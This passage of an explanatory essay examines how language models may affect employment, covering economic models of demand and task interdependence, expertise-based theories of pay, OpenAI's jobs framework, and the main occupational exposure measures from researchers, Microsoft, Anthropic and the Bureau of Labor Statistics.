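But the expert is needed only while the check does not cover everything, and even the work of checking that a formal statement means what it should may shrink. Xena discusses a computer-checked proof by the AI company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that no person is known to have checked carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem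 from them.

Automated checking can even put human work at a disadvantage. On the day that Alpöge released his 17-million-line machine-checked proof, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared the draft with colleagues months before, and Williams reports that they were still working through it after volunteers had certified Alpöge's proof. A journal editor who received both would find Alpöge's much easier to trust, even though it is longer.

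Mathematicians still have work that no checker can do. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that rushing to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians who advise OpenAI called its October release "the beginning, not the completion". Universities also employ most research mathematicians partly to teach. There may still be fewer paid jobs for mathematicians than before, since explaining and organising results may take fewer people than trying to prove them did.

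Beginners probably have the most to fear from this arrangement. A senior programmer can review fifteen features a week because they spent years writing them, and a doctoral student often learns research on the kind of modest open problem that a model can now solve in an afternoon. If employers pay only for reviewing, experienced people could earn more while newcomers struggle to get the experience that reviewing requires. That would fit Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs better than Thiel's about mathematical people. It could happen in any field where a senior person can check a draft faster than a junior one can write it.

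## The case that exposure does not by itself threaten a job

Many economists who study automation reject the assumption that a job is in danger once a model can do most of its tasks. People who expect writers to lose work first tend to make this assumption, as do people who expect programmers to lose it first. But customers may buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, and the tasks left for people may become more valuable. Automation can also change who is able to do a job, as well as how many people it takes. Employment and pay in an exposed job can therefore rise or fall.

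### Demand for cheaper work

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Imas imagines a company with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. A new tool lets each of them make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the company needs one worker and fires nine. If a lower price brings in more than ten times as many orders, it has to hire more workers.

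Economists describe customers' response by the demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. A simple rule connects it to jobs. Suppose a model makes a share s of a worker's time k times faster. The labour needed for each unit of output falls from 1 to

a = 1 − s + s/k

where 1 − s is the work that the model does not affect and s/k is the time that the rest now takes. If the price falls in line with labour, it also changes by the factor a. With a demand elasticity of e, the quantity sold then changes by the factor a⁻ᵉ. Employment is labour per unit multiplied by the number of units, so it changes by the factor

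a × a⁻ᵉ = a¹⁻ᵉ

If workers can do half of a job twice as fast, a is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and sales have to rise by a third to keep everyone busy. The table gives the change in employment for three elasticities. Its second column follows the rule exactly, and the other two columns relax an assumption.

| Demand elasticity | Labour is the only cost and the price falls fully | Labour is half of the cost | The company does not cut its price |
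| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −13% | −20% | −25% |
| 1 | No change | −14% | −25% |
| 1.5 | +15% | −8% | −25% |

When half of the price covers other costs, such as offices or the AI itself, a 25% saving in labour cuts the price by only 12.5%. Demand elasticity must then exceed about 2.15 for employment to grow. The problem is worse for technical writers, because customers buy the software and the manual is a tiny part of its cost. A cheaper manual will hardly increase software sales, so the writers' jobs depend on whether their employer wants more documentation.

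A company with few competitors may keep the savings as profit rather than cut its prices. Its customers then have no reason to buy more, so it needs 25% less labour however elastic demand is. It could spend the profit on new products, though these may not need the same people. State schools usually charge nothing, so a government that saves teachers' time must choose between smaller classes and fewer teachers.

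The rule also assumes that quality stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, employment would hold steady if the product became good enough for customers to want about 15% more of it at any given price. If readers stopped trusting machine-written articles, a publisher might sell fewer of them even at a lower price.

Finally, the rule covers only one occupation and assumes that people's incomes don't change. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models what happens when many companies automate at once. In the model, workers who lose their jobs spend less, but each company bears only part of the resulting loss of sales, so companies automate more than they would if they bore all of it. A copywriter could lose work this way even if demand for advertising is elastic, because the advertiser's customers have less to spend.

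### What the remaining tasks are worth

In many jobs the tasks depend on each other, which the demand rule ignores by treating a job as a sum of separate hours. A beautifully written manual with one wrong command may be useless. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model of production in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one weak step lowers the value of all the others. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

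*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. Suppose a technical writer spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks: interviewing engineers, drafting, testing the instructions and organising the site. The quality of each task is the hours spent on it divided by ten, and the value of the whole is the product of the four qualities, so all of them start at 1. If a language model takes over the drafting at a quality of only 0.8, the writer has 13⅓ hours for each of the other three tasks, and their quality rises to 1.33. The value of the whole almost doubles, to 0.8 × 1.33³, or about 1.9, even though the drafts are worse.

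Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. It can raise the worker's pay, because the remaining tasks determine how good the product is. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks one at a time, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

The example assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, but a third more interviewing probably doesn't make the interviews a third better. If quality rose with the square root of time, the gain would be about 23%, and if extra time made no difference, the value would fall by 20%. The mechanism therefore helps people who are short of time for something important, and many technical writers would say they never have enough time for testing.

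Dario Amodei, who gave a stark warning about entry-level jobs in 2025, sounded more like these economists in May 2026, when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans thinks this could happen, for instance if lawyers who no longer review documents spend that time on strategy and attract more clients. But the lawyers might also have less work, and firms would then need fewer of them.

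The number of tasks in a job also matters. Imas supposes that a company can automate one task for $10 million. If that is the only task in the job that still needs a person, the company saves the whole wage, but if nineteen others remain, it still has to employ someone. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who score much higher on exposure. The same reasoning applies within marketing. A freelance copywriter who receives a brief and sends back 500 words has roughly one task from the client's point of view, while an employee who also chooses the audience, negotiates with the sales team and manages the budget has many.

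In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used CVs to find employees at real companies who built AI tools, worked out what the tools did, and matched them to tasks in O*NET. They looked at an occupation's average exposure and at whether that exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. A tool that only files expense reports frees time for the worker's other tasks, but a customer service chatbot can help with nearly everything in the job, which leaves fewer other tasks to spend the saved time on. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) give automatic telephone switching as an extreme case, because it took over so much of the operators' work that demand for them fell sharply.

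Companies that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, so Hampole and colleagues looked for differences in adoption that had little to do with the companies' prospects. Companies tend to keep hiring from the same universities, and some of those universities began to produce many more AI specialists than others. Over five years, an occupation with average exposure one standard deviation higher lost about 14.5% of its share of a company's jobs. When exposure was more concentrated in a few tasks, by one standard deviation, the share rose by about 7.5%. Companies that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the remaining loss.

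The data end in 2023, so nearly all of these tools came before the spread of language models. A model that can draft, summarise, translate and write code probably affects more of an office worker's tasks than a single-purpose tool did. If so, exposure has become less concentrated, and workers have lost some of this protection.

### Who can do the work that is left

Computers took over a lot of routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but employment and pay in the two jobs moved in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimate that between 1980 and 2018 the number of American accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Over the same period the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

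Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) attributes the difference to which tasks the computers took over. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problems that needed training, so fewer people were qualified for the job and those who were could earn more. Inventory clerks lost their hardest tasks, such as working out prices, and kept counting and stocking shelves, which almost anyone could do. The paper describes the inventory clerk's job as "more accessible but less lucrative".

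To test this on 303 occupations, they estimated how much expertise each task takes from the words in its official description, on the theory that a writer uses a rare, specialised word such as "conduit" only when a common one will not do. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared. Where the lost tasks were easier than the rest of the job, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, relative to other occupations. Where the lost tasks were harder, the opposite happened. Separately, occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink.

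The measure gives some odd results. Executives score low because their task descriptions use many vague phrases like "improve efficiency". Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because companies had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model rules out this possibility by assuming a demand elasticity above one. Average pay could also have risen partly because the worst-paid clerks left. The broader pattern is harder to explain away because it appears across hundreds of occupations and in both directions.

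Autor has applied the theory to proofreaders. "Proofreading used to mean spell-checking," he said in a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, adding that the job now involves helping people write. Proofreaders' pay had risen and their numbers had fallen, as with the accounting clerks. But a language model can also help people write. If it takes over that part and leaves only a final check before printing, any careful reader can do the job, and the theory predicts lower pay. It also predicts that more people will enter the occupation, which seems unlikely because authors can do the final check themselves.

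For a technical writer, the prediction depends on whether drafting is the easy or the hard part of the job. If it is easier than understanding a complicated product and questioning its engineers, which few people can do, a model that drafts leaves fewer but better-paid specialists. If plenty of people can question engineers but few can write a clear page, the model opens the job to support staff and developers. Autor and Thompson assume that the remaining tasks stay within the occupation. If a company gave those tasks to its developers instead, more people would write documentation, but the statistics would show only a drop in the number of technical writers.

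Programming may well split into work that requires more expertise and work that requires less. For an experienced programmer, writing routine functions is the easy part, and designing a system and finding its faults are hard. But a shopkeeper who wanted a website used to be held back by not being able to write any working code. The same model could therefore make programming work harder to qualify for at a bank, where someone has to answer for the payments system, and easier to qualify for on small websites.

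People in the same occupation can also fare differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 kinds and had a language model estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each kind. They inferred what individual workers were good at from their pay and job changes in a long-running American survey. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code, and their pay as an economist then indicates how well they write.

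They used these estimates to simulate how pay changes when language models automate the most exposed tasks, which mostly involve processing information. In highly exposed office jobs, people who specialise in those tasks leave and earn less. Their colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stay and earn more. The biggest gains go to people who were poor at processing information and can now enter these jobs. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people are doing the work.

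A technical writer who excels at turning notes into clean pages could lose, while one who excels at getting answers from engineers could gain, even though both have the same exposure score. Freund and Mann's results are a projection that holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so they cannot show how many jobs there will be. The projection also takes its exposed tasks from Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings, and models have improved greatly since then, including at dealing with customers.

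### OpenAI's four paths

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), which OpenAI published in April 2026, examines whether AI can do much of the work in each of 921 American occupations, whether the job still needs a person, and whether lower prices would increase demand enough to make up for the labour saved. A job may need a person because the law requires one, the service depends on a relationship, or the work is physical. Court reporters are among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most American jurisdictions a person still has to certify the transcript.

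The table gives the shares of jobs on each path, with examples from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026).

| Path | Share of jobs | What puts an occupation there | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High exposure, little need for a person, too little extra demand | Proofreaders, telemarketers, data-entry clerks |
| Reorganise | 24% | High exposure, a strong need for a person, too little extra demand | Software developers, teachers, lawyers |
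| Grow with AI | 12% | High exposure and enough extra demand | Tutors, mental-health counsellors |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear pressure in the near term | Electricians, plumbers |

OpenAI sells the models and benefits if lawmakers believe the transition is manageable. It filed its summary of the scheme under "Global Affairs". The news site Axios, which saw the research first, presented it as less gloomy than other forecasts. Yet Richmond expects that employment may fall both in the jobs that reorganise and in those at higher risk, which together make up 42% of all jobs.

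The demand figures are the weakest part, as Richmond more or less admits. They come from OpenAI's own models, which estimated how much more people would buy within two or three years if the price fell by 10%. The estimates for teachers range from 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites found 0.72. If half of a teacher's work became twice as fast, the demand rule implies that employment would fall by about 18% at 0.3 and about 8% at 0.72. AI might also cut some prices by far more than 10%, and nobody knows whether demand would respond in the same proportion.

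OpenAI has also classified occupations inconsistently. On April 16, Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) listed software developers among the jobs that could grow and teachers among those facing the least immediate change. Nine days later, OpenAI listed both as likely to reorganise. The argument for growth in software jobs is that people will want much more code when it is cheap. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, told Axios that people had wrongly assumed the world would always write a fixed amount of code. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show whether demand for code will grow faster than each developer's output.

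### When models take over the remaining tasks too

These protections all depend on AI leaving some work for people. The best objection to the economists' case is that AI may leave less each year.

When most of a job speeds up, demand has to grow very fast to keep everyone employed. If half of the work becomes twice as fast, the company has to sell a third more. If 90% becomes ten times as fast, it has to sell 5.3 times as much, and if 99% becomes a hundred times as fast, about 50 times as much. Customers might well buy a third more documentation or software at a lower price, but a payments company seems very unlikely to need 50 times as many pages about refunds. Richmond concedes that AI could eventually make some output so abundant that demand no longer protects the workers who produce it.

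The focus mechanism could fail more suddenly. A reader of Imas's essay drew this lesson for office workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." Suppose the model now does three of the technical writer's four tasks at a quality of 1, and the writer spends all 40 hours interviewing engineers, at a quality of 4. The finished work is worth 4. If the model also did the interviews at a quality of 1, the work would be worth 1, so the writer adds 3. Once the model can interview at a quality of 4, the writer adds nothing.

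This makes steady employment less reassuring. Anthropic points out that if jobs work as Gans and Goldfarb describe, AI might affect employment only after it has reached every task in a job. An occupation could look safe in employment data for years while models became able to do most of its tasks.

Companies may also give a model tasks that people still do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* attributes this to the cost of checking the model's work. When a model does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last one, so letting the model do one more step can cost less than stopping for a person to do it.

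Suppose a technical writer takes five minutes to choose a code example for a page, and a model then drafts the page with a 90% chance of getting it right. The writer takes 20 minutes to check each draft, and if it is wrong, the model starts again. Checking takes 20/0.9 minutes on average, or about 22, so the writer spends about 27 minutes in total. If the model also chooses the example, again with a 90% chance of success, the whole page is right 81% of the time. The average checking time rises to about 25 minutes, but the writer no longer spends five minutes choosing. The company saves a couple of minutes a page by giving the model a task that the writer does better.

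Chaining works best when the steps that AI can do are next to each other. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* reports that people use AI for fewer of the exposed steps in a workflow when those steps are scattered than when the same share of steps is exposed but grouped together. A job that keeps switching between the screen and other people may therefore be safer than its exposure score implies. But as models become more reliable, longer chains become worthwhile, and a company may hand over several steps at once.

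In Autor and Thompson's model, expertise does not protect an occupation permanently. Once machines can do the occupation's hardest task, anyone can do the remaining work, and pay falls to the level of other unskilled work. Employment rises at first as new people enter the occupation, then slowly declines. A programmer who keeps a job because reviewing code is difficult is safe only while models are worse at it than the programmer is.

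Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made models good at mathematics, could bring that point closer. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) measures how suitable occupations are for this training, and notes that models could surpass the best workers at tasks where a computer can check the answer. But a developer first has to build a training environment for the work, which makes sense only if the wages saved cover the cost.

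The objection is persuasive about where automation could lead, but an exposure score cannot show when a particular job will be automated. That depends on the task that is hardest to automate, which for a technical writer may be noticing what the engineers forgot to mention. People also keep some tasks for reasons unrelated to ability. A school needs an adult in the room with young children even if a model explains fractions better. The court reporter's protection is less secure, because a legislature could remove it without any advance in AI.

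## Which occupations the exposure measures rank highest, and where they disagree

Researchers have scored nearly every American occupation for its exposure to language models, but the scores do not show whether work with words or work with numbers is more exposed. When people rated jobs' exposure to ChatGPT alone in 2023, writing jobs ranked near the top. Mathematicians also ranked near the top when the ratings included software built around the model. In records of how people use AI, programmers rank first in Anthropic's data, while users of Microsoft's chatbot mostly wanted help with learning, communicating and writing.

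The measures agree much more closely about manual work. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, describes how the Budget Lab at Yale University compared seven measures. All seven gave plumbers minimal exposure, but they disagreed more about the jobs ranked near the top.

### Whether a model could halve the time

Eloundou and colleagues had people and, separately, OpenAI's GPT-4 rate tasks from O*NET. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT alone could at least halve the time it took, 0.5 if that would also need software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. The work had to be good enough that whoever received it would not notice or care that a model had helped. An occupation's score, β, is the average over its tasks.

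They also calculated a lower score, α, which gives no credit for tasks that need extra software, and a higher one, ζ, which gives full credit. β is halfway between the two. The choice of score greatly changes the estimate. In the version published in Science in 2024, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that models with simple interfaces could affect over half of the tasks in 1.8% of jobs, but that share rose to just over 46% when they counted current and likely future software.

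Based on human ratings, survey researchers had the highest β (84.4%), followed by writers and authors (82.5%), with translators and interpreters just behind, then public relations specialists (80.6%) and animal scientists (77.8%). All but the animal scientists work mainly with words. Based on GPT-4's ratings, the top five were mathematicians (100%), blockchain engineers (97.1%), court reporters (96.4%), proofreaders (95.5%) and correspondence clerks (95.2%).

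Human raters and GPT-4 differed widely on mathematicians. The human raters gave them a ζ of 100%, meaning that a model with the right software could halve the time for every task. But mathematicians are not in the human raters' top five for β, so their β was at most 77.8% and their α at most 55.6%. The human raters therefore judged that at least 44% of a mathematician's tasks needed extra software, while GPT-4 rated ChatGPT alone as enough for all of them. GPT-4 probably overestimated the models of 2023, but its rating looks more reasonable after the proofs of 2026.

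The ratings have other weaknesses. The raters were the researchers and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and the annotators mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. In 81% of cases, people and GPT-4 agreed on whether ChatGPT alone could halve the time a task takes, but much of that was agreement that it could not, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22.

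The rankings above also give every task equal weight, so for technical writers, arranging for material to be typed and duplicated counts as much as writing it. Eloundou and colleagues admit that ignoring the importance of tasks gives some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

### Which skills go with exposure

O*NET also records how important various skills are in each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues put each skill on a scale from 0 to 1 and used a regression to estimate how exposure changes with one skill while the others stay the same. The coefficient for programming was 0.62, so if two occupations differ only in how important programming is, one at the top of the scale has a β about 62 percentage points higher than one at the bottom.

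| Skill | ChatGPT alone (α) | Extra software at half weight (β) | Extra software at full weight (ζ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | +0.64 | +0.62 | +0.61 |
| Writing | +0.37 | +0.47 | +0.57 |
| Mathematics | −0.13 | +0.16 | +0.45 |
| Science | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Critical thinking | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.13 |

The 2023 paper lists 0.79 for mathematics in the last column, but the figure should be 0.45. β is the average of α and ζ, so each β coefficient must be the average of the α and ζ coefficients. The values in the paper's last column seem to be shifted by one row.

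These results support neither side in the dispute between words and numbers. Programming is associated with higher exposure, even more strongly than writing is. Mathematics is associated with lower exposure when workers have only a chatbot, but with higher exposure when they also have software that can, for example, run calculations. Models in late 2026 routinely use such tools, so the last two columns are now more relevant for mathematicians.

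The negative figure for critical thinking means that, among jobs that need equal amounts of reading and writing, those that need more critical thinking are less exposed. It doesn't mean that people who think for a living are safe, because jobs that need a lot of critical thinking usually need a lot of reading and writing too, and those skills raise exposure. The simple correlation between critical thinking and exposure is positive, at about 0.65 in Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026).

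Wan and colleagues measured exposure with an updated rubric and with a simulation in which a language model plays a worker. The model lists the steps of a task and the minutes each takes, reads a chatbot's answer to a realistic request, and estimates how many minutes the chatbot would save at each step. They ran the simulation three times for each task and took the median. They called a task moderately exposed if the chatbot cut the task's time by at least 25%, and highly exposed if it cut the time by at least 50%.

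For tasks with at least moderate exposure, the two methods gave nearly the same correlations, about 0.75 for writing, 0.57 for programming and 0.53 for mathematics. They differed widely for high exposure. Under the rubric, programming had the strongest correlation of any skill, at 0.52, while writing and mathematics were both at 0.32. In the simulation, the correlations were only 0.09 for programming, 0.10 for mathematics and 0.21 for writing. All the skills together explained 53% of the differences between occupations under the rubric, but only 8.5% in the simulation.

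One of their examples, the task of writing and revising programs, suggests why. The simulated programmer splits it into eight steps that take 290 minutes in all. Outlining the core algorithm takes 45 minutes, and the chatbot saves 25 of them. But it saves only 10 of the 45 minutes spent studying the existing system, and 10 of the 30 spent finding out what the product manager wants. Over all eight steps it saves 115 minutes, or about 40%. (The final score leaves out some steps that belong to other tasks.) A rater who thinks of the task as typing code would call it highly exposed, while one who considers all eight steps would call it moderately exposed.

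The simulated worker is a language model, so its estimates of how long tasks take are guesses. The simulation also assumes the worker uses a chatbot. An AI agent that can read the existing system itself would probably save more of those 45 minutes.

### Scoring abilities instead of tasks

Felten, Raj and Seamans based their 2021 index on the abilities that a job requires. Survey respondents judged how closely ten applications of AI were related to abilities people use at work, and the researchers combined these judgements with O*NET's records of the abilities each occupation needs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the index in its guide *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*.

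The 2023 version of their index, made for language models, put telemarketers and many college teachers near the top. Both jobs depend heavily on understanding and producing speech and text. The economist Levanon notes that the index also ranks managers, analysts and lawyers among the most exposed.

This measure best supports the view that teaching is at risk, but it leaves out much of what teachers do. A model may be excellent at explaining things but unable to detect that half the class has stopped listening. Anthropic uses teachers as its example of a less exposed occupation because AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. The two measures may also describe different kinds of teachers, since university lecturers spend less time managing a class than primary school teachers do.

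### What people ask Copilot and Claude to do

Records of use avoid the need to guess what models could do. For *Working with AI*, a Microsoft study unrelated to Anthropic's report of the same title, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) examined 200,000 conversations that Americans had with the company's free chatbot, Bing Copilot, between January and September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to O*NET work activities, which are broader than tasks and apply across occupations. It classified what the user wanted to do and what Copilot did separately. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the user's activity is repairing equipment and Copilot's is teaching.

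An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. An occupation's "AI applicability" is then the sum, over the activities that count, of

c × s × w

where c is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the request, s is the share in which it could do at least a moderate part of the activity, and w is the activity's importance in the occupation. The final score is the average of the results for users' goals and for Copilot's actions.

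Suppose a technical writer's job is 60% writing and 40% examining products. If Copilot completes 90% of writing requests and can do a moderate part of the work in half of them, writing adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27 to the job's score. If hardly anyone asks Copilot about examining products, that part adds nothing, so the score is 27%. Even a job that consisted entirely of writing would score only 45%. A score of 39% can therefore be high, and it does not mean that Copilot can do 39% of the job.

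Copilot did best at communicating, explaining and writing, and worse at analysing data and making images. This supports the view that work with words is more exposed, but the results come from a free chatbot in 2024, before models became good at data analysis. They may also make teaching look more exposed than it is, because Copilot is often used to explain things, such as how to fix a printer, that people wouldn't hire a teacher for.

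The scores are fairly close to the 2023 ratings, with a correlation of 0.73. Tomlinson and colleagues think the ratings were too low for some occupations, including proofreaders and software developers.

In March 2026, Anthropic published its own measure, called observed exposure. It starts with tasks that, according to Eloundou and colleagues, a language model could speed up, and keeps those that appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gives automated use full weight and augmented use half. An occupation's score weights each task by the time it takes.

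Take a simplified, invented job that consists of 50% drafting, 30% updating existing pages and 20% interviewing. A model alone can halve the time for drafting and updating but cannot speed up the interviews, so the theoretical score, weighted by time, is

β = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Suppose people leave the drafting to Claude but work with it on the updates. The observed exposure is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

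If nobody used Claude for the updates, observed exposure would fall to 0.5, although the model could still do them.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%. Occupations with a score of zero, including cooks and lifeguards, employ 30% of workers.

Computer and mathematical occupations have a theoretical exposure of 94% but an observed exposure of only 33%. Counting augmented use at half weight cannot explain the whole gap, because observed exposure would still be about 47% if people used Claude for all the theoretically exposed work and always worked alongside it. Many of the tasks must therefore have little or no recorded use. The 75% figure for programmers is a poor guide to the category, which contains far more software developers than programmers.

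Claude is especially popular for coding, so a measure based on its use will tend to rank programmers high. The choice of data can also change where clerical jobs rank. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* reports that several clerical occupations rank low on current use of AI but high on potential exposure. But Anthropic's figures put data entry near the top for use as well. Those figures include requests that other companies' software sends to Claude automatically, which is probably how a company would automate data entry.

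Conversations also do not show what the user's job is. Bick and colleagues found this problem with editing, and it probably affects coding too. If a marketer asks Claude for a script to sort customer records, the request matches a programmer's task and raises the programmers' score. O*NET may not list writing scripts as a marketing task, in which case the request does not raise the marketers' score.

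O*NET can understate coding even for software developers. Its list for them has 17 tasks, including analysing what users need and directing software tests. With equal weights, each task counts for about 6% of the job, so the few that involve writing code count for much less than half, even for a developer who codes most of the week. Anthropic's time weights are meant to correct this, but they are estimates from a language model.

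### Scores for six occupations

The table compares the ratings with the measures based on use. "Outside both top fives" means that an occupation's β was not among the five highest in either people's or GPT-4's ratings, so it was at most 77.8% in people's ratings and at most 95.2% in GPT-4's. The applicability figures come from slides by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and appear to be Microsoft's scores.

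| Occupation | Theoretical exposure | Exposure based on use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer programmers | Outside both top fives | 75%, the highest of any occupation (Anthropic) |
| Mathematicians | 100% by GPT-4's ratings, at most 77.8% by people's | 39% applicability |
| Technical writers | Outside both top fives, though writers and authors scored 82.5% with people | Below the programmers' 75% |
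| Proofreaders | 95.5% by GPT-4's ratings, at most 77.8% by people's | Higher than the 2023 ratings implied (Tomlinson and colleagues) |
| Market research analysts | Outside both top fives | 35% applicability |
| Teachers | Outside both top fives, though many college teachers rank near the top on abilities | Below the programmers' 75% |

Percentages in different columns are not comparable, since a 39% applicability score may rank higher than 60% on another scale. Even within the first column, changing the rater can change the mathematicians' score by more than 20 percentage points, more than the gap between any two occupations in the human raters' top five. The score for market research analysts, which also covers marketing specialists, is only slightly below the mathematicians'.

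Marketing jobs seem particularly hard to rate. Search marketing strategists, who try to make a company appear higher in search results, had the most variable scores of any occupation that Eloundou and colleagues rated. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes research by Yin and colleagues, who found that models also gave differing ratings for advertising managers. In the same research, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

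### Different raters and better evidence

Many researchers now have a language model rate exposure, because it is much cheaper than paying people to read nearly 19,000 tasks. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores* compared the ratings of three leading models given the same rubric and tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. In one analysis of American counties, switching models changed the estimated effect of exposure from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant.

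Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, blame asking a model for an answer without giving it any evidence. Their system searches 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts for material relevant to each task and gives a model what it finds, along with facts about the occupation, such as how much the work depends on meeting people face to face. The model then estimates whether an AI agent of 2026 could halve the time the task takes.

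The evidence made the ratings far more stable. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its words more randomly, changed the label on more than 20% of tasks without the evidence and less than 1.6% with it. Stable ratings can still be wrong, so the researchers had five people compare the labels in 200 cases where the two methods disagreed. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the other label in 24.3%. However, the judges were the researchers and members of their group, and they often disagreed with each other.

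Scores based on evidence were also slightly closer to Anthropic's observed exposure, which Mouchel and colleagues take as a sign that they are more realistic. They may be right, but news articles mostly report where companies already use AI, which could pull the scores towards current use even where models could do much more. The system also rated more tasks as unexposed than GPT-4 had in 2023, even though models had improved greatly since. Some of GPT-4's ratings were surely too high, but the system also had little evidence for occupations that journalists rarely write about.

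Theoretical scores go out of date as models improve. In 2023, raters gave half credit to work that needed extra software, such as a tool that lets the model browse the web. An agent in 2026 can browse the web without extra software. The old scores also reflect what GPT-4 could do for a mathematician, so they don't account for models that can prove new theorems.

### The government's exposure categories

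On August 27, 2026, BLS combined five sources to classify the exposure of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high. Three of the sources are theoretical: the 2021 index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and ratings that Eisfeldt and colleagues obtained from GPT-3.5. The other two are the Microsoft and Anthropic measures of use.

The scales are not comparable, so BLS replaced each score with the share of occupations that scored lower on the same measure. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the average of the two ranks based on use. For example, an occupation that ranks at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on the theoretical measures and at 0.7 and 0.5 on use gets the figures 0.8 and 0.6. A clustering program then grouped occupations with similar pairs of figures. BLS estimated 211 missing ranks from the other sources.

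Using the median limits the effect of one badly wrong source, but the five sources are less independent than they seem. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied Eloundou's rubric, and Anthropic counts only tasks that Eloundou's ratings marked as exposed. A flaw in the rubric can therefore affect three of the five sources, and a mistake in Eloundou's ratings can affect two. If the raters decided that a model could not help with a task, Anthropic's measure does not count it as exposed, even if people use Claude for it every day. This probably does not happen often, since only 3% of recorded Claude use was for such tasks.

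The technology news site TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the "very high" category. They include web developers and customer service representatives. The category is only relative to other occupations, so no occupation would change category if models became twice as useful for every job.

BLS warns that an exposure category does not forecast employment, pay or productivity, or estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers. The category also does not distinguish automation from augmentation. An occupation with very high exposure may grow, and low exposure does not necessarily make an occupation safe. All three theoretical sources describe AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier.

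### How the government projects jobs

BLS publishes separate ten-year employment projections, which show which occupations it expects to grow. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the agency extends past trends and assumes that technology will progress about as fast as it has before. The agency then adjusts the result for new developments, but only where the evidence is convincing. It describes the projections as what would happen under these assumptions, not as a forecast.

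In the early 2000s, BLS projected a decline in photo processing jobs, although the historical data did not yet show one, because digital cameras were already replacing film (BLS 2025). The effects of language models are harder to predict than those of digital cameras were, because a model that writes code might replace programmers or lead companies to order much more software. In a presentation on its methods, BLS expected generative AI to have a "mixed effect" on computer occupations and to reduce employment in several business and office occupations.

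According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects employment from 2025 to 2035 to grow by nearly 4% for web developers and fall by 5% for customer service representatives, though both jobs have very high exposure. It expects computer and mathematical occupations as a group to grow by 7%, about twice the rate for all jobs. These projections support the view that technical work will gain, but only if the past is a good guide to how fast AI will improve. BLS acknowledges that recent developments might make technological progress faster than before.

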